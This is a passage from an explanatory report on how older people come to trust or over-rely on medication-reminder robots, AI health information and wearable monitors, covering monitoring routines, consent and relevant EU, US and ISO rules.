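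There is little evidence on this objection. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, the labels and note did not increase mental effort, and their effect on intention to verify was about the same for people with more and less digital skill. But reading a note is much less work than acting on it, and many of the participants had help. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, the risk cards left people who dislike analytical thinking less confident about when to use AI, and only people who already understood AI gained confidence.

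The objection is therefore strongest against warnings, which leave the user to work out what to do. It is weaker against looking in the box, because users can see that a compartment is empty without remembering the past hour, though they still need adequate eyesight and have to understand the rule. A designer can reduce the user's work further by shifting it first to the machine, through a better sensor or a lock, and then to the pharmacist, who only has to mark the dangerous medicines once and update the list when the prescription changes.

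The daughter's time also matters. Before the robot came, she rang every evening, or 50 times in 50 days. The robot calls her only ten times in the same period, but at unpredictable times, and she has to deal with each call at once. She may prefer to keep ringing every evening, which would also give her a chance to notice errors that the script misses.

Some people will not manage the check. If the man keeps taking the next day's postcard however the robot words it, a politer or clearer sentence will probably not protect him from a double dose. He then needs a locked box or someone to hand him his tablets, and the robot should stop telling him to take them.

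## Checking trust once the robot is in daily use

A robot that passes every test in its first month can become unsafe within a year, even if nothing in it breaks. For example, the man's memory may get worse until he never remembers taking a tablet. He will then agree with every reminder, and with the robot's original wording he would probably follow them all. In the daughter's record of 200 reminders, that would raise his compliance from 97% to 100%, which would look like an improvement to anyone who read only the log, but it would also raise his double doses from eight to ten.

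Qiu and colleagues point out that many care robots run on commercial language models whose behaviour may differ between versions. If a pharmacist approved the robot's answers in March, someone needs to check them again after an update in June.

A long period without errors can also lead people to stop checking the robot. If it gets only one reminder in 100 wrong, the daughter has about a one in three chance of finding no errors in four weeks of counting tablets (0.99¹¹² = 0.32). After a few such months she may reasonably decide that counting on Sundays is a waste of time and stop, which would leave her father without his main protection against the robot's errors.

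### Habitual reliance on AI health information

*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who habitually rely on AI, a habit it calls learned dependency, are worse at telling accurate health information from inaccurate. The researchers ran one experiment with 338 students and repeated it with 563 online workers, whose average age was 32.

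Each participant saw a hospital's discharge instructions next to a version written by the language model GPT-4o. The researchers randomly gave some participants an accurate version and others one with critical medical details changed, in three places for the students and six for the workers. Some versions also had key passages in bold. Participants used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate their trust and to rate statements about how much they depend on AI.

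On average, people trusted the accurate versions more, but this difference was smaller among those who depended more on AI. For the online workers, the regression gives:

trust in accurate text − trust in inaccurate text = 0.203 − 0.459 × D

Here D is how far a person's dependency score is above the average. The predicted differences are:

- 0.66 points for someone whose score is one point below average
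- 0.20 points for someone with an average score
- −0.26 points for someone whose score is one point above average

So the model predicts that people who scored more than 0.44 points above average trusted the inaccurate text at least as much as the accurate one, even though the original instructions were beside it. A straight-line model may exaggerate this reversal, but it is fairly clear that the accurate text's advantage in trust shrank as scores rose (95% interval for the coefficient −0.577 to −0.340). The students showed a similar pattern (−0.399, interval −0.695 to −0.104). Bold type made no detectable difference in either experiment, although it marked all six errors in the second.

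The experiments randomised accuracy and bold type but not dependency on AI, which participants reported themselves in a single session. They therefore do not show that using AI for months makes people less careful. Careless readers may both depend on AI and miss its errors, or people who already trust AI may use it more.

The questionnaires make the result harder to interpret. Among the students, dependency and trust scores overlapped so much that the researchers could not show that the two scales measured different things. The workers' trust scale was better in this respect, but two of its four items were "I trust AI tools" and "AI tools are trustworthy". A person could agree with both and still notice every error in the text on the screen.

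Ahmed and colleagues did not test patients, and only 19 of the workers were over 50. The clearest evidence that people become more accepting of an assistant when it performs well is still the experiment by Jones and colleagues with a reliable assistant, which also took place in a single session. To find out how a year with a reminder robot affects trust, researchers would have to test the same older people at the start and again every few months.

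### Judging a device by how one feels

Older people's trust in health devices does not rise steadily over months of use. In *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used wearable or home health monitors for at least four months. Many had long-term conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease.

At first the users judged devices by price, brand and appearance. One person, choosing between two devices with similar screens, bought the one that cost about four times as much because "you get what you pay for". Later they judged a device by what it did. Several took detailed charts and fast updates as signs that it was working hard, even when they could not explain the charts. They also took delays, lost connections and an uncomfortable strap as signs that the readings were unreliable.

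With longer use, many participants compared the readings with how their bodies felt. One ignored reports of bad sleep on days when they felt fine but believed them on days when they woke up tired. Another believed high heart rate readings after exercise, when the heartbeat was easy to feel, but thought similar readings at other times were exaggerated. A third had concluded that a device was accurate during a run but not when the wearer was sitting.

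These rules are sensible where people can feel what the device measures. Where they can't, the same rule can confirm an error. High blood pressure, for example, usually causes no symptoms. Suppose a man's blood pressure is high on 20 days out of 100, and he feels unwell on 5% of days whatever his blood pressure is. He compares how he feels with two monitors:

- A perfect monitor matches his feelings on 77 days: 76 when his pressure is normal and he feels well (80 × 0.95), and one when it is high and he feels unwell (20 × 0.05).
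- A broken monitor that always shows "normal" matches his feelings on all 95 days when he feels well.

He would trust the broken monitor more, and his trust would grow each day he felt well. A reading can also influence the feeling it is compared with, since someone who has just read that they slept badly may start to notice they are tired.

Meng and colleagues did not test the devices, so nobody knows whether the participants' judgements were right. They also relied on participants' memories instead of watching them use the devices. Still, they usefully suggest that designers show how good the sensor's contact is, mark gaps in the data, state the situations in which readings are less reliable, and label whether an alert has a clinical basis.

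The man in the kitchen uses his memory in the same way when he thinks, "The robot must be right, because I don't remember taking it either." His not remembering is evidence that the robot is right only if he would have remembered taking the tablet. The daughter can listen for this reasoning and, if she hears it, point him to the compartment.

### Robots with language models in use

Failures that a user can hear may reduce trust, though not necessarily to the right level. The Swedish older adults who talked with a robot based on GPT-3.5 encountered slow and repetitive replies and language errors, as well as the interruptions, incoherent answers and outdated information already described. In another deployment reviewed by Qiu and colleagues, from 2024, the system gave a fallback response to 47% of logged user inputs because its confidence in having understood them was low. This is safer than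 guessing, but a user who gets such a response about half the time may reasonably stop asking questions.

A conversation can fail when the robot mishears, when the language model composes a reply, or when the robot speaks it. Some failures depend on the user's memory. In a comparison of a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot in dementia care, people talked readily with all three but found the robot more demanding because they had to call it by a particular name to get its attention. Robbie, the robot in the Marquis home, avoids part of the problem by ending a question with "Please answer yes or no", AP reported.

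Later systems have often done better. At the geriatric day-care unit where a language model reduced comprehension failures, the robot's acceptability rating rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30 over successive versions, and its usability rating rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100. Residents of a retirement home generally liked a robot that led them through mental exercises, despite delays and speech problems. In a study of a humanlike robot, most older people stayed engaged and called it a good listener, but replies that did not suit their mood disrupted the rapport.

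Qiu and colleagues conclude that unreliability is a major barrier to trust. This is plausible, but most of the results they cite concern acceptance, engagement or ease of use, not whether people's trust matched the robot's accuracy. Whether a robot interrupts people or converses smoothly, its reminders may be right or wrong. If users judge the whole machine by its delays, as Meng and colleagues' participants did, an update that only makes it talk more smoothly could raise their trust in its medical answers.

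The deployments were also short. Two of the longer ones lasted four and five weeks. UTMB's planned home study of ElliQ will last about eight weeks, which may be long enough for the novelty to wear off but is probably too short to follow a decline in memory.

Few research teams report how often their robots fail, how often errors almost cause harm, or how often a person has to step in. Qiu and colleagues want reporting these figures to become standard. A care manager can already ask a supplier for them and for the software version they apply to.

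### What staff can do

Care home staff can notice changes that a relative who visits once a week would miss. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* asked 23 people at one nursing home, including five residents, eight carers and five therapists, about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk with them to the therapy room.

Carers wanted the robot to alert them if it could not find a resident or if the resident seemed unwell. Therapists wanted to know when someone refused to come. Both groups wanted to be able to step in, and carers also expected to help the robot, for instance by getting a resident dressed. Everyone agreed that residents should have the final say on whether to attend. If the robot alerts staff to a refusal, they can ask the resident why and may learn whether the resident distrusts the robot or simply doesn't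 want to go.

The carers also worried that automation could undermine responsibility. Alerts can add to this problem, because staff who rely on them may assume that all is well when none arrives, even though the robot may have failed to detect that a resident is ill. Staff therefore need to make some checks at fixed times, whether or not the robot has sent an alert, and one named person on each shift should be responsible for these checks.

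The interviews describe what people expected of a robot that was not yet in use. They can't show whether staff would still answer its alerts after six months, particularly if many turned out to be trivial. The home should record how long staff take to respond, and cut the least useful alerts if responses slow.

### A monitoring routine

Researchers have not tested how often to check a user's trust, so the intervals here are only a starting point. They should be shorter for dangerous medicines and for people whose condition is changing quickly.

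The robot's log should include:

- each reminder, what the sensor registered, and what the robot heard the man answer
- each call for help, who answered, and how long it took
- any time the robot was off, muted or offline
- the version of the software and the language model, and the date of each update
- each change to the medication schedule, and who made it

The daughter should keep her own record of the tablet counts, errors that almost caused harm, and anything he says about the robot. She should keep it outside the robot's app, because a single fault could otherwise affect both her record and the robot's.

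| When | What to check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Compare the compartments with the log, and talk through any error with him | Daughter or carer |
| Every month | Ask him one plain question about the reminders, and see whether he looks in the box before he answers the robot | Daughter or carer |
| Every three months | Repeat the television test with a few wrong announcements | Someone he knows, with his agreement |
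| After every update | Repeat the empty-box test and put a fixed set of health questions to the robot | Maker or care manager, with a pharmacist to mark the answers |
| After a hospital stay, a new prescription or a change in who visits | Fill in the table of possible losses again | Daughter, with the pharmacist or nurse |

The television test needs a new set of programmes each time. He may also get better at that test without becoming more careful about tablets, so the weekly count matters more.

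Some events should lead to a review straight away:

| Event | Who needs to know | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| He takes a second dose of a dangerous medicine | Emergency services if he is unwell; otherwise the pharmacist or doctor at once | Get medical advice, then stop the robot's reminders for that medicine and have someone hand it to him |
| The sensor misses four or more lids in a week | Maker and daughter | Test the sensor and go back to daily counts |
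| He stops disagreeing with the robot, or stops looking in the box | Daughter, and his doctor if his memory seems worse | Repeat the television test |
| He mutes or unplugs the robot | Daughter or carer | Ask him why before switching it on again |
| Nobody answers two of the robot's calls in a row | Everyone on the contact list | Change the list or the hours |
| Nobody has counted the tablets for two weeks | A second relative or the care manager | Count them that day, and share out the task |

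The last event is included because the routine can lapse. The daughter can't be relied on to report that she has forgotten to count, so a second person needs to see the dates.

The threshold of four missed lids is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the robot usually gets one reminder in 20 wrong, about 5% of weeks with 28 reminders will contain four or more errors, causing a false alarm roughly every 20 weeks. If an update doubles the error rate, about 30% of weeks will reach the threshold, and the daughter will find out after about three weeks on average. With a threshold of three, she would find out in about two weeks but have a false alarm roughly every six. Neither threshold would reveal a bad update soon enough to protect him, so somebody should test the robot before he uses the new version. The tester should open the lids as he does, including leaving them ajar.

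### Consent when memory declines

The man may have agreed to all this when the robot arrived, but a year later he may not remember the conversation or that the robot keeps a log. He should therefore decide as much as possible early on, while he can still weigh the choices. He and his daughter can write down what the robot records, who may see it, and what he would want if he could no longer decide, such as whether to keep the robot if it began to upset him.

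He should be able to agree to some kinds of recording and refuse others. In the nursing-home interviews, residents expected the robot to keep their conversations confidential, while carers made an exception for information about residents' physical and mental condition. For the kitchen robot, the daughter needs only the medication log for the weekly check, not transcripts of his chats, and he may refuse to share those. If she worries about scams, she can ask him separately whether the robot may warn her about requests for money.

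Before each test, she should explain the monitoring again in a sentence or two and ask whether he still agrees. His ability to decide may vary from day to day, and he may be able to decide about a television test but not about who holds his medical data. When he cannot make a particular decision, whoever has legal authority where he lives must make it, guided by what he wrote. Qiu and colleagues note that carers may support consent for people with cognitive impairment. But a carer who saves hours of work with the robot also has an interest in keeping it, so a nurse or another relative can provide a second opinion.

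Consent given on his behalf is not enough if he objects. If he covers the robot with a towel or becomes distressed when it speaks, someone should switch it off and arrange another way to give him his tablets while they find out why.

### What laws and standards require

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the aim or effect of such a system is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025.

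The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a care robot for older people, which could breach the ban if it exploited their situation to force them into activities against their will and caused serious psychological harm. The guidelines add that the ban does not affect assistive robots in general. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. *Recital 29* of the Act also protects lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, including rules on consent.

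A company can breach the ban without intending to, because a harmful effect is enough. But the system must exploit the vulnerability, and the exploitation must plausibly cause the harm. A missed lid is more dangerous to the man because of his poor memory, but the ban probably doesn't cover it because the robot isn't exploiting that weakness. A companion that used his confusion to sell him expensive and useless remedies would be a much stronger case. The European Commission does not count loneliness alone as a vulnerability under this ban. The Act's separate ban on manipulation and deception may still cover companies that exploit loneliness.

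The ban therefore covers some cases in which a system exploits misplaced trust. It does not require anyone to measure reliance, repeat tests or inform relatives, and it does not help a man who ignores good reminders.

Article 14 of the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. But it concerns overseers, who may not be the patients, and it does not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Whether a home robot counts as high-risk depends on what it does and which product laws cover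 it.

In the United States, New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

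These notices address a mistake like Thongbue Wongbandue's, but California's test is whether a reasonable person would be misled, and someone with dementia may be misled more easily. Someone with memory loss may also forget a single notice within minutes, yet California's law as enacted requires repeated reminders only for users known to be minors. Jones and colleagues showed in their experiment with GPT-5 that recognising a chatbot as a machine does not reliably protect people from its false answers. Neither law requires operators to check whether users rely on a chatbot too much, and a robot that only gives pill reminders would probably fall outside both.

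The main international safety standard for these machines is ISO 13482. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers personal care robots and names three types: mobile servants, robots that assist people physically, and robots that carry them. It applies to non-medical uses and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Manufacturers who follow it must assess hazards such as collisions, battery faults and incorrect autonomous decisions, reduce the risks, and give users proper instructions.

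A wrong reminder might count as an incorrect decision under the standard, but the contents list of the 2014 edition has no heading on users' trust or over-reliance. BSI's consumer guide, *Personal care robots*, states that the standard does not cover ethical issues. The standard also left more complete figures for groups such as elderly people to future editions.

A second edition of the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics*. The earlier draft in ISO's *Robotics* (2024) covers stationary robots, so it would fit the robot in the kitchen better, and it adds requirements on cybersecurity and data privacy. It still excludes medical devices and mainly covers human safety. A care manager who buys a robot that meets the standard still has to ask the maker how often its reminders are wrong, and find out whether the person using it can tell when they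 are.
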